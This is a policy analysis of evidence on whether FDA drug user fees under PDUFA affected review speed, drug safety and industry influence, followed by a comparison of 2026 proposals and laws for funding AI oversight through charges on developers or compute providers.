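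This comparison has more cases than GAO's, so it is less vulnerable to chance, but changes in the FDA's own practice could affect it more because the agency decides when a warning is needed. After the Vioxx withdrawal, the FDA came under pressure to warn more readily, and in 2007 Congress gave it the power to order label changes. More drugs also treated serious diseases, for which doctors accept greater risks. In a commentary republished by PNHP, a doctors' group, the physician Sidney Wolfe concluded that faster review had probably made drugs less safe, but he blamed the changes in law and attitude that came with PDUFA as well as industry money.

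The evidence behind approvals has also become thinner. According to AJMC, the share of approvals based on at least two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to establish that a drug works, fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 52.8% in 2015–2017. Special programs for serious diseases encourage companies to apply with less evidence, so the decline doesn't show that reviewers became less careful.

Two studies looked at reports of serious adverse reactions, such as those that led to hospitalization or death, and reached opposite conclusions. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and found that drugs reviewed faster had more reports of serious reactions. This held after she controlled for how widely each drug was used, how novel it was, the condition and age of the patients, and whether it was already on sale abroad. After she accounted for review speed, the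 user-fee measures had little association with reactions. That suggests PDUFA affected safety mainly by making reviews faster, rather than through the source of the funding.

Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used similar controls for drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002. They found no association between a drug's review time and the number of serious reactions reported in its launch year and the next two years. Novel drugs had more reports of serious reactions, as did drugs that reached the United States soon after their first launch elsewhere.

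They had expected that PDUFA could either raise or lower the safety risk. A reviewer with less time will miss more, so shortening reviews without adding staff raises the risk. But PDUFA also paid for more reviewers, which lowers the risk for a review of the same length. A 12-month review by a larger team may be as thorough as a 24-month review by a smaller one, particularly if the application spent much of the 24 months waiting in a queue.

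The studies covered different drugs, which may explain part of their disagreement. Olson included drugs approved before the fees began, when reviews were slower, so her sample probably covered a wider range of review speeds. Nearly all of Grabowski and Wang's drugs entered the market under PDUFA.

Grabowski and Wang's study also controls for earlier launches abroad, which removes from its estimate one way faster approval could expose American patients to unknown risks. When most new drugs reached other countries first, American reviewers could learn from the side effects that appeared there. Faster reviews helped to end that advantage. GAO cites a finding that the United States was the first market for 49% of the new drugs it approved from 1996 through 1998. Grabowski and Wang's result is therefore consistent with reviewers working as carefully as before while patients lost a source of protection.

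Neither study can fully separate the effect of review speed from the effect of the type of drug. The FDA gives the fastest reviews to drugs for the sickest patients, who have more bad reactions whatever they take, so fast reviews look more dangerous than they are. Reviewers may also take longer over drugs that worry them, which biases the comparison the other way. Most reports of bad reactions come voluntarily from health professionals, so a drug in the news may collect more of them than an equally harmful one that isn't.

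### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline could do harm even if the average review is long enough. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after PDUFA, the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the original article, the deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

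FDA economists checked the data against the agency's records and disputed the findings. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected errors in their data but stood by their conclusion that drugs approved close to a deadline carried more risk. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline.

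A separate team, Downing and colleagues (2017), followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that about a third later had a serious safety problem, as The People's Pharmacy's *Do Quick Approvals Mean More Safety Concerns?* reported. Most of these problems led to warnings, and only three led to withdrawals. Drugs approved close to their deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, but drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the rest.

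Together, those two results count against the idea that short reviews are dangerous in themselves. Drugs with clear evidence get approved quickly and tend to have few safety problems later. The drugs still under review near the deadline are the harder cases, and they might have caused more problems even if reviewers had taken another six months. A deadline effect of this size could therefore reflect rushed decisions, difficult drugs or both. The 2012 study found some evidence of rushing in records of the FDA's outside advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines reduced discussion late in the review.

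The FDA can also save time before an application arrives. Under its breakthrough therapy program, senior staff advise companies that are still testing promising drugs for serious conditions. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) found that the program shortened late-stage development without a detectable loss of safety. The extra staff attention may explain this, although the program also selects drugs that looked unusually good from the start.

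### Which cause each study can isolate

Each study compares different things, and that limits which of PDUFA's three changes it can say anything about.

| Study | What it compares | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Years before and after the act | None of the three changes |
| Berndt and colleagues | Actual approval times with the earlier trend | The whole act from the earlier trend |
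| Carpenter and colleagues | Periods with more and fewer FDA staff | The amount of money from its source |
| Olson | Faster and slower reviews, with user-fee measures included | Review speed from fee funding |
| Grabowski and Wang | Faster and slower reviews | Review speed from the type of drug, in part |
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn; Downing and colleagues | Approvals near a deadline and at other times | Deadlines from money and its source |

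The deadline studies make the cleanest comparison. Drugs approved in April and in June of the same year went through an agency with the same budget, staff and dependence on industry, so none of those can explain why one group did worse.

The effect of the funding source is the hardest to isolate, because the FDA began to collect fees and accept deadlines under the same law. Carpenter and colleagues found that the source mattered little for review speed, and Olson found the same for adverse reactions. But neither could observe an FDA with the same staff and deadlines but no industry money. The companies that paid the fees also helped negotiate the deadlines, so some of the harm that researchers attribute to deadlines may be due to industry funding.

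### Weighing earlier access against unsafe drugs

Even if faster approval let more harmful drugs through, patients as a whole could still have gained from getting useful ones sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to compare the two effects using a single measure. Philipson was an economic adviser to the FDA's commissioner during part of the research.

They used the approval-time model from the earlier paper by Berndt and colleagues to estimate how much later each drug would have arrived without PDUFA. For 284 drugs with sales data, they projected sales over 15 years under patent, then shifted those sales later by the estimated delay. Money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, sales under patent were worth $1,149 billion with PDUFA and about $14 billion less without it. After production costs and the fees, the companies gained $11 billion.

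The authors next estimated the gain to patients, which economists measure as the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The low estimate assumes that patients benefit only after the patent expires, because companies capture all the value until then. The high estimate assumes that patients also benefit while the patent is in force. The authors then divided the total gain by the value of a year of life, which they set at $100,000 or $300,000.

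| Benefit of faster approval | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to companies | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Gain to patients | $7 billion | $19 billion |
| Total, after rounding | $18 billion | $31 billion |
| Equivalent life-years at $100,000 each | 180,000 | 310,000 |
| Equivalent life-years at $300,000 each | 60,000 | 103,333 |

To estimate the losses, they counted the deaths reported to the FDA for the nine withdrawn drugs, 3,252 in all. They used each person's age and sex to estimate how much longer that person would have lived, for a total of about 55,600 life-years lost. Vioxx accounted for 21,815 of these. They assumed that the FDA would have rejected all nine drugs without PDUFA, that none of the drugs helped anyone, and that everyone whose death was reported would otherwise have had a normal life expectancy. They therefore called the total an extreme upper bound and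 compared it with gains of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

That comparison sets estimated years of life lost against dollar gains converted into life-years, and well over half of the low-case gain is company profit. The headline range uses only a value of $100,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the low-case gain falls to 60,000 life-years, barely more than the loss.

Comparing the gains and losses in dollars is fairer. In 1992 dollars, the losses are $4.4 billion if a life-year is valued at $100,000 and $13.2 billion if it is valued at $300,000. The total gain exceeds the losses in every case, but the gain to patients alone is $7 billion in the low case, which covers the smaller loss and only about half of the larger one. Whether PDUFA's gains exceeded its losses therefore depends partly on whether drug company profits should count as a benefit.

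The true harm could also exceed the "upper bound". Doctors don't report every death that a drug causes, and may not recognize the drug as the cause when it raises the risk of something common, such as a heart attack. The count leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on the market and about 16,000 people who went to the hospital and survived. Philipson and colleagues acknowledge that those hospitalizations, if valued highly enough, could outweigh the entire gain from faster review.

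## Did the fees give drug companies influence over the FDA?

Industry money could change a regulator in ways that counts of unsafe drugs would not show. The FDA might ask for less proof that a drug works, or neglect tasks that companies care little about, without approving any drug that later has to be withdrawn. Scholars call the general problem regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts the interests of the firms it regulates above those of the public.

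Fees could lead to capture in several ways. Officials might fear losing the money. Companies might use the renewal talks to get rules they like. Performance goals might pull staff away from work the goals don't cover. Reviewers might come to see applicants as customers.

Signs of industry influence don't show that the fees caused it, because companies also lobby agencies that taxpayers fund. *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), an Institute of Medicine report that the FDA commissioned after the Vioxx withdrawal, notes that the industry has a powerful influence on politics and regulation whether or not it funds the agency. The case against fees is stronger if the influence grew after the fees began in 1992, is greater where fees are larger, or follows from the wording of a fee law.

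### Dependence on the payers' money

The program's design makes it unlikely that the FDA would approve a drug because its maker has paid, which would be the crudest form of influence. A company owes the application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, and the agency pools the money. *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026), published by the trade association BIO, states that fees "do not influence or guarantee approval of any specific drug".

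The yearly program fees on approved drugs give the FDA little financial reason to approve more of them. The FDA sets its revenue target before it sets the fee for each drug, so one more drug on the market mostly lowers the fee for the others.

The FDA's dependence on the industry as a whole is harder to dismiss. Fees supplied 42.5% of the FDA drug center's budget in 2006. By 2025 they supplied more than 70% of the agency's budget for human drugs (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*). Companies can't withhold this money from year to year, but the Institute of Medicine expected the industry to push for changes to the fees at the next renewal if the FDA kept missing its deadlines. Some of the staff it interviewed knew they would lose their jobs if companies got the fees abolished and Congress didn't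 replace the money.

If dependence makes regulators lenient, those with larger fee shares should approve more drugs. Demasi (2022), in *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, collected figures from six regulators that allow a rough check:

| Regulator | Budget from industry fees | Decisions that were approvals | New drugs approved by expedited routes, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
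| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% |
| United States | 65% | 69% (drug center), 29% (biologics center) | 68% |
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |

Among the five regulators that disclosed an approval rate, those that got a larger share of their funding from fees tended to have higher approval rates, but only loosely. The correlation is about 0.66 if the drug center's figure is used for the United States, and chance would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in five. Expedited approvals show no such pattern. The FDA used them most despite having the second-lowest fee share, and Australia's regulator, which had the highest, used them little.

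Approval rates also depend on what companies submit. A regulator that warns companies early about weak applications will reject fewer applications, and a small country may mostly receive drugs that larger regulators have already examined. The fee shares aren't fully comparable either, since the American and Canadian figures cover only drug budgets. A better test would follow one regulator as its dependence on fees grew. For example, researchers could look for changes in the European agency's decisions between 1995 and 2010, when fees rose from 20% to 75% of its funding.

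Australia's regulator told Demasi that its funding does not create a conflict of interest and that legislation prescribes its fees. The sociologist Donald Light called the same arrangement "a fundamental conflict of interest". Another sociologist, Courtney Davis, would accept a levy on drug companies, but called PDUFA the worst kind of arrangement because companies help renegotiate the FDA's goals at every renewal. If Davis is right, a regulator that gets nearly all its money from a fixed charge could be more independent of industry than the FDA.

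### The companies' seat in the negotiations

If the talks give companies influence, fee renewals should contain more of what companies want than other drug laws do. For *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) read every renewal act up to that point, along with the public comments and meeting minutes for the 2022 round. They found that the provisions changing the FDA's powers or procedures dealt with the evidence needed for approval, faster approval routes, industry's part in FDA decisions, what companies may tell doctors about their drugs, and when generic copies can enter the market.

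Most of the changes favored industry, by lowering standards, shortening approval times or involving companies more closely in decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest three reasons: the FDA depends on the fees, Congress must renew the law before it expires, and companies must be included in the talks. The 1997 act that renewed the fees, for example, also allowed the FDA to approve a drug on the basis of one clinical trial instead of two. Lurie and Wolfe criticized this change on behalf of Public Citizen in *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals*.

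These findings show that the changes became law through fee renewals, but not that companies obtained them in the fee talks. An FDA presentation describes the talks as limited to improvements in the review process, with "No discussion of policy". Congress writes the law, and its members can attach other measures to a bill that they must pass. They have also used renewals to strengthen the regulator, perhaps against industry's wishes. HHS, the FDA's parent department, reported that the 2007 renewal gave the agency new powers over drug safety.

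Mitchell and colleagues also had no comparison group of drug laws passed without a fee renewal. Those laws might favor industry just as often. And they counted shorter approval times as a gain for industry, although patients had demanded them too.

The deadline's main effect may be to discourage Congress from changing the fee programs. O'Leary (2013) wrote that the 2012 renewal passed quickly and almost unanimously because the FDA and the companies both supported it and much of the agency's funding was at stake. The renewal expanded the existing system and avoided hard questions about how the programs should work. Members who tried to renegotiate the terms would have put the reviewers' salaries at risk.

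Patient and consumer groups are supposed to balance the companies' influence, but they meet the FDA separately. Ziaks and colleagues examined the minutes of 22 such meetings from the last three completed rounds. Patient and disease groups made up the largest share of the organizations attending. Only one insurer or other organization that pays for drugs took part in any of the three rounds. "Regulatory flexibility" came up at 18 meetings and safety monitoring after approval at 14.

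Of the 54 attendees whose links the researchers checked for the latest completed round, 45 had ties to the drug industry. Those ties include leadership roles and joint projects as well as money, so the count doesn't mean that 45 people argued for the companies. The minutes also lack the detail needed to tell whether the meetings changed the final deal. Still, it is doubtful that groups with industry ties can offset the industry's influence.

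Zelenay proposed making the fees permanent, an idea the Institute of Medicine cites. This would weaken the companies' position because the FDA would no longer have to worry about the fees expiring. But Congress would lose its main opportunity to correct the program, which it has used to fix at least one serious fault.

### Speed and the neglect of safety monitoring

The FDA had too few staff and too little money to watch for harm once drugs were on sale. If performance goals distorted an agency's priorities, it would put more resources into the work the goals cover and less into the rest. The Institute of Medicine's committee found this pattern in the FDA's drug center. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of review staff paid from fees rose from 600 to 1,320. The office that monitored drug safety grew from 52 people to 90, and fees paid for eight of the 90.

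The safety office had about $1 million a year for outside studies of drug side effects, which was too little to complete one major study. The committee wanted at least $10 million. The office's staff acted as consultants to the reviewers who had approved the drugs and had almost no authority of their own. The FDA had to report to Congress each year on its review speed, but its goals didn't cover safety monitoring.

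The Institute of Medicine committee had no objection to performance goals in principle. It was more troubled by the "strings" on how the FDA could spend the money. Even after Congress loosened the limits in 2002, the agency could spend only about 5% of the fees on safety monitoring. The committee thought Congress had given companies a considerable role in deciding what the fees would pay for, and that the "core problem" might be the companies' power to shape the performance goals.

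This is the strongest evidence on capture that the fees themselves had an effect, because the fee law included the spending limits. But the fees were not the only cause. Congress could have paid for more monitoring out of taxes and didn't, and reviewers trained on controlled trials often distrusted the looser data that the center's safety staff worked with. The size of the safety office also exaggerates the imbalance, since the whole center estimated that in 2004 it devoted 393 full-time posts to the safety of drugs after approval.

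Drug companies didn't resist the correction. Loew (2007) told Congress that PhRMA, their trade association, supported a plan to spend about $150 million over five years on drug safety, including 82 more staff. The final law provided more than that. But the correction came 15 years into the program, after a national scandal, which shows that an agency can neglect work for a long time if nobody negotiating the fees asks for it.

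### Pressure on reviewers

Critics have long complained that the FDA came to see drug companies as "clients". Reviewers are well placed to know, and several surveys have asked them about pressure to approve drugs:

| Survey of drug reviewers or scientists | Replies | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen, 1998 | 53 of 172 (31%) | 34 of 38 who compared periods felt more pressure to approve new drugs than before 1995 |
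| Federal health department's inspector general, 2002 | About 396 of 846 (47%) | 18% had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2006 | 219 of 1,303 (17%) | 19% had felt such pressure |

The last two rows come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS 2006 Food and Drug Administration Survey* (2019). The advocacy group took its question from the inspector general's survey and got nearly identical answers, which suggests that roughly a fifth is a fair estimate for those who replied. People with a grievance may be more likely to reply, so the share among all staff could be lower.

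In Lurie and Wolfe's 1998 survey, FDA reviewers named the drug center's management more often than the industry as a source of pressure for faster approvals. Of the 38 who answered the question, 26 named management, 19 named Congress and 18 named the industry. Thirteen reviewers said a supervisor had asked them to change their opinion, usually toward approval. Others welcomed the faster pace, including one who thought it long overdue and doubted that it had harmed safety.

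Managers may have passed on pressure from the fee deadlines to reviewers. *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2003) reports that 40% of reviewers with at least five years' service thought the process had become worse for in-depth scientific review, mainly for lack of time. More than half considered six months too short for a priority review. One in five reported little or no room to express scientific disagreement. Meetings of outside advisers on new drugs fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001, partly because the FDA had fewer applications and partly because managers had little time to arrange meetings.

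Yet 78% of reviewers in the same survey were confident in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs work. The inspector general found no harm to public health but had not looked for any, and reviewers denied in interviews that they ignored important data to meet a deadline. In 2002, 65% of staff were mostly or completely confident in the center's decisions on a drug's safety, but only 34% were as confident in its monitoring of drugs already on the market. The lower confidence in monitoring fits the Institute of Medicine's findings on where the money went.

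None of these surveys took place before 1992, so we can't use them to tell whether fees increased the pressure. Older complaints suggest that some pressure existed before the fees. In 1977, a government panel investigated claims by FDA employees that officials approved substandard drugs under industry pressure and mistreated staff who objected. According to the Institute of Medicine, the panel found no widespread improper influence, but it did find that supervisors had unfairly disciplined some dissenters, which it blamed on poor management.

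Agencies funded mostly by taxes, without drug-style fees, can also face heavy industry pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Government food safety scientists report political, corporate interference* (2010) covered a survey of federal food safety staff. Almost half said they had seen corporate interests force an agency to withdraw or significantly change a protective measure in the previous year, and 45% had seen members of Congress do the same. Drug reviewers were asked different questions, so the two groups' results can't be compared directly.

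In a 2012 survey of FDA scientists, 24.6% believed that business interests carried a lot of weight in the agency's final decisions, and 30.6% believed that political interests did, according to the trade publication In Vivo. RAPS reported that 76.2% of FDA scientists surveyed in 2011 thought the agency's leaders struck the right balance between safety and access.

Public Citizen later asked for regular, anonymous and independent surveys of reviewers as part of the 2022 renewal. Asking the same questions each time would show researchers whether pressure on reviewers rises as fees make up a larger share of funding or as a renewal approaches. Scattered surveys by different groups cannot show this.

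### Lower standards of evidence

In a 2020 *JAMA* paper, the drug policy researchers Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim traced changes in drug approval over several decades. They concluded that the FDA "has increasingly accepted less data and more surrogate measures", as quoted in *PDUFA Reauthorization Kickoff Meeting*, a presentation for Public Citizen (Abrams, 2020). A surrogate measure is a laboratory result or scan that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. The researchers' figures in the previous section also showed that fewer approvals now rest on two main trials.

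Kesselheim told Demasi that the accelerated approval route openly lowers the standard of proof, because it accepts surrogate measures that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In 2021 the FDA used this route for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its outside advisers had voted against approval. The drug reduced a protein in the brain, but researchers disputed whether this would help patients. Kesselheim resigned from the advisory committee in protest.

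Capture would lower the FDA's standards, but other forces pushed in the same direction. AIDS activists demanded earlier access before any drug company paid a fee, and the FDA created accelerated approval separately from PDUFA. Congress authorized approvals based on a single trial. Companies and patients had also long told members of Congress that the FDA was too cautious. The effect of the fees therefore can't be separated by timing from that of a broad political shift toward faster approval, which included the fees.

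The FDA also still rejects drug applications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in 2026 that the agency sends too many rejection letters for drugs it later approves. Companies would complain about a friendly regulator too, but they would have less reason to if it approved everything they submitted.

The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. Closer contact between the FDA and companies could explain much of this rise. The agency's drug center held 1,021 formal meetings with companies in 2001, and good advice leads to better trials and applications. Frequent meetings can also make reviewers more sympathetic to the companies they advise. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links successive fee packages to a "more cooperative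 relationship" between the FDA and companies, but cooperation alone is a poor measure of capture, since some of it benefits patients.

### Paying for drug review entirely from fees

Some policymakers have wanted to charge companies the whole cost of review. President Trump's budget request for 2018 proposed this for drugs and medical devices, but Congress passed the smaller fee agreements that the FDA had already negotiated. To replace the tax money it spent on drug review in 2025, the FDA would have needed about 29% more fee money than it used that year, and Congress would have had to repeal the rule that sets a minimum for tax spending.

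Supporters argue that timely approval is a valuable service and that the companies that profit from it should pay. Full fee funding would also protect reviewers from cuts in the annual budget. An older objection to fees is that review exists for the public's benefit. In 1958 Marion Folsom, whose department then included the FDA, refused to introduce fees partly for this reason, according to an FDA history. Officials couldn't identify a service to any particular company that would justify a fee, and they worried that fees would damage informal cooperation with industry.

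Drug companies had their own reasons to want taxpayers to keep contributing. Full fee funding would break the original bargain and make companies pay more for the same service. They also worried about appearances. In 2000, when fees were approaching half of the review budget, PhRMA's Alan Goldhammer said the association didn't want people to see "an industry-driven program". FDA approval is worth less to companies if doctors and patients suspect that the industry controls the agency.

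A larger fee share would also make each renewal riskier. If the fee law lapses now, tax money can still support some reviewers, but under full fee funding almost everyone's salary would depend on a deal with the industry. The Institute of Medicine wanted taxes to pay for its proposed safety work. If Congress wouldn't provide enough, one alternative was a ten-cent tax on each prescription, which would raise more than $100 million a year. Companies would have no renewal to negotiate if the tax were permanent, although the Institute's committee expected consumers to bear the cost, with poorer people paying a larger share of their income.

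## Which laws and proposals would charge AI developers, and for what?

New York has enacted a law that makes large AI developers pay for the state's oversight of them, and a bill in Congress would create a narrower federal fee. Neither charge funds model testing. Several more ambitious proposals would use industry money to fund testing, but none had become law by December 2026.

### New York's assessments

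New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version in December 2025 and the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

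Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), "large frontier developers" will pay for the office. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. A start-up below the revenue threshold pays nothing, however capable its model is. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but a model that New Yorkers can use online would probably qualify.

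The charge is an assessment that the department must divide in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't specify what measure to use. The choice could greatly change what each developer pays. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and covers five developers. One belongs to a technology group with $400 billion in revenue, and the other four have $25 billion each. If the department divides the cost by revenue, the first developer pays $4 million and the others pay $250,000 each. If it divides the cost equally, each pays $1 million. The office can write rules for carrying out the act, so it could probably settle the question without new legislation.

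The assessments cover the cost of administering the whole act, including indirect costs. Most of the office's work is handling information. It reviews incident reports, which developers must send within 72 hours. Every three months, it receives summaries of developers' own risk assessments of models they use internally. It can pass these documents to other agencies, and from 2028 it must write a yearly report for the governor and legislature. It also keeps a public list of large developers.

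This oversight doesn't include model testing, because the act doesn't tell the office to evaluate models and gives it no right of access to them. An expert at the office might notice that a developer's summary looked weak, but could not rerun the test to check. Lawmakers could change this by requiring developers to submit models for testing. The assessments would probably also pay for that work, because they cover the cost of the whole act.

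Unlike the FDA's drug fees, New York's assessments have no expiry date or performance goals, so developers have no regular renewal at which to bargain over deadlines. They can still lobby for changes to the law, which has already changed once. The March amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

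A company that fails to file the required disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. If it doesn't pay its assessment on time, the office can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed. Both penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The act also bans companies from operating a frontier model in New York without paying, which is a much stronger threat.

### The FRONTIER Act's registration fee

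The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose a similar but much narrower charge. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require large developers to register with that official every year.

A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The spending test would cover some companies that New York's revenue test excludes. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending over three years would owe the federal fee but not the New York assessment.

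Registration would involve little more than a form with the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Under section 4(k)(4), the Under Secretary would have to charge fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which deals only with registration. New York's law uses similar language but covers the cost of "this article", meaning the entire act, so its fees fund a regulator rather than just a list of developers.

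The federal fee would therefore be low. If two officials ran the registry at a cost of $200,000 each, and ten developers registered, each developer would owe $40,000. A developer that didn't register or pay on time would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, which would add up to the same amount after four days.

No fee would fund most of the government's work under the bill. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The office would also receive incident reports and license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that the largest developers would have to hire. The summary mentions no fee for any of this work, but it also omits the registration fee. Without another source of money, the Commerce Department would depend on appropriations.

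The gap could matter most in an emergency. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. A private evaluator's report might supply the evidence, but the registration fee couldn't pay for the government testers needed to check that report or to examine a model that no private evaluator had flagged.

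The bill could also undo New York's assessments. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and the summary lists the RAISE Act as a target. Without those rules, New York would have little to administer and so little to charge for.

### ControlAI's licensing agency

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a much more powerful regulator. ControlAI is an advocacy group that wants the government to prohibit superintelligent AI. Its brief would turn the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025) into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Developers would need a license to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of New York's threshold. Large data centers and companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need licenses. The agency could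 order that a dangerous model be shut down.

The brief devotes one sentence to funding. It suggests that the agency could charge the companies it regulates, as the FDA does, "to align incentives and to ensure prompt regulatory action". It doesn't say how much the fees would be, which licenses would require one, or whether taxpayers would still contribute.

ControlAI's FDA comparison links to the generic drug program, which charges factories as well as the companies that own the drugs. A similar system for AI could charge data centers as well as developers. That would add many more payers, because the proposed threshold for a data center is 10^17 operations per second, which about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach.

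The FDA's reviews became faster under PDUFA, which gives some support to ControlAI's hope that its proposed agency would act promptly, although the source of the money probably mattered little. But speed is an odd priority here, because ControlAI wants the agency to forbid some models altogether. Drug companies pay the FDA in the hope of getting a product approved, whereas some AI developers would be paying an agency whose mandate was to stop what they were trying to build. Those developers would have a strong reason to lobby for smaller fees. If developers paid only when they were granted a license, the agency would also lose income each time it refused one.

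To keep the agency independent, ControlAI proposes a panel of commissioners with staggered terms and a near-equal split between the parties. Such a panel now offers less protection than it once did. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Fees might shield the agency's budget from politicians, but the president could still dismiss the commissioners.

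### FINRA and the proposals modeled on it

Other proposals would give the work to a self-regulatory organization, a private body that the industry funds and the government supervises. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which writes rules for them, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to federal court.

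FINRA receives no appropriation from Congress. Its members pay a yearly assessment based on their gross revenue, a charge for each registered employee, a small fee on trades, and fees for services such as licensing exams. About 3,000 firms share the cost, which limits how much FINRA depends on any one of them. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

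An AI version would differ from both a government user fee and direct payment. Developers would have to pay and could not individually choose or dismiss the tester, but the testers would work for a private organization whose board included people from the industry.

Mark Thomas, a law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

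Government interventions had given the companies a practical reason to be interested. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the interventions excessive, according to the Bloomberg report, which Claims Journal republished. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's recommendations. Drug companies accepted fees in 1992 partly to get quicker decisions, and AI developers might similarly pay for more predictable ones, though none has yet had to agree to a specific bill.

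The versions differ on the points that matter most for funding:

| Version | Government supervisor | Who pays | What the body would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Hassabis | Federal government | AI industry | Dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, for up to 30 days before release |
| Bessent | SEC, in the July report | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thomas | An agency built from part of CAISI | Providers of computing power | All covered models before use, including internal ones |

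*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy that the Council on Foreign Relations published in July 2026, gives the details of the 30-day review. Companies would at first take part voluntarily. Once the process had proved effective, they would have to complete it before releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis wants the industry to pay for the experts and the computing power, and government agencies and national laboratories to help design the tests.

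Bessent's plan is harder to assess because the administration hasn't published it. In July, it was still unclear how the body would be funded or what it would test. Gadinis wrote in September that the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official, so the supervisor may have changed.

Thomas gives the most detail about money. He would put an assessment on compute providers, the companies that supply processing power for AI, instead of charging developers directly. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set the assessment's minimum and maximum as percentages of spending on computing. The self-regulatory organization would draw up its own budget, and its government supervisor would have to approve it.

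For example, if customers spent $200 billion a year on computing and the law allowed a levy of between 0.02% and 0.1%, the organization could raise between $40 million and $200 million a year. Even $40 million would be four times CAISI's reported annual budget. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer is paid about $1 million a year, so half of the $40 million would pay for 20 engineers.

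A levy on computing would spread the cost beyond the few companies that train frontier models, so no single developer could use its share of the funding as leverage. It would also raise money when someone ran a foreign or freely downloadable model on American computers. A fee on developers would be hard to collect in those cases, because a Chinese company that gives its model away may have no American business to charge.

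But the levy would make many companies pay for risks they don't create. A hospital that rented processors to analyze scans would help pay for tests of models it never used. The largest cloud providers include Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, so the funding might still come from companies with an interest in the results. Thomas doesn't explain how the levy would treat a developer that runs its own data centers. If it covered only rented computing, developers could reduce what they owe by building more data centers.

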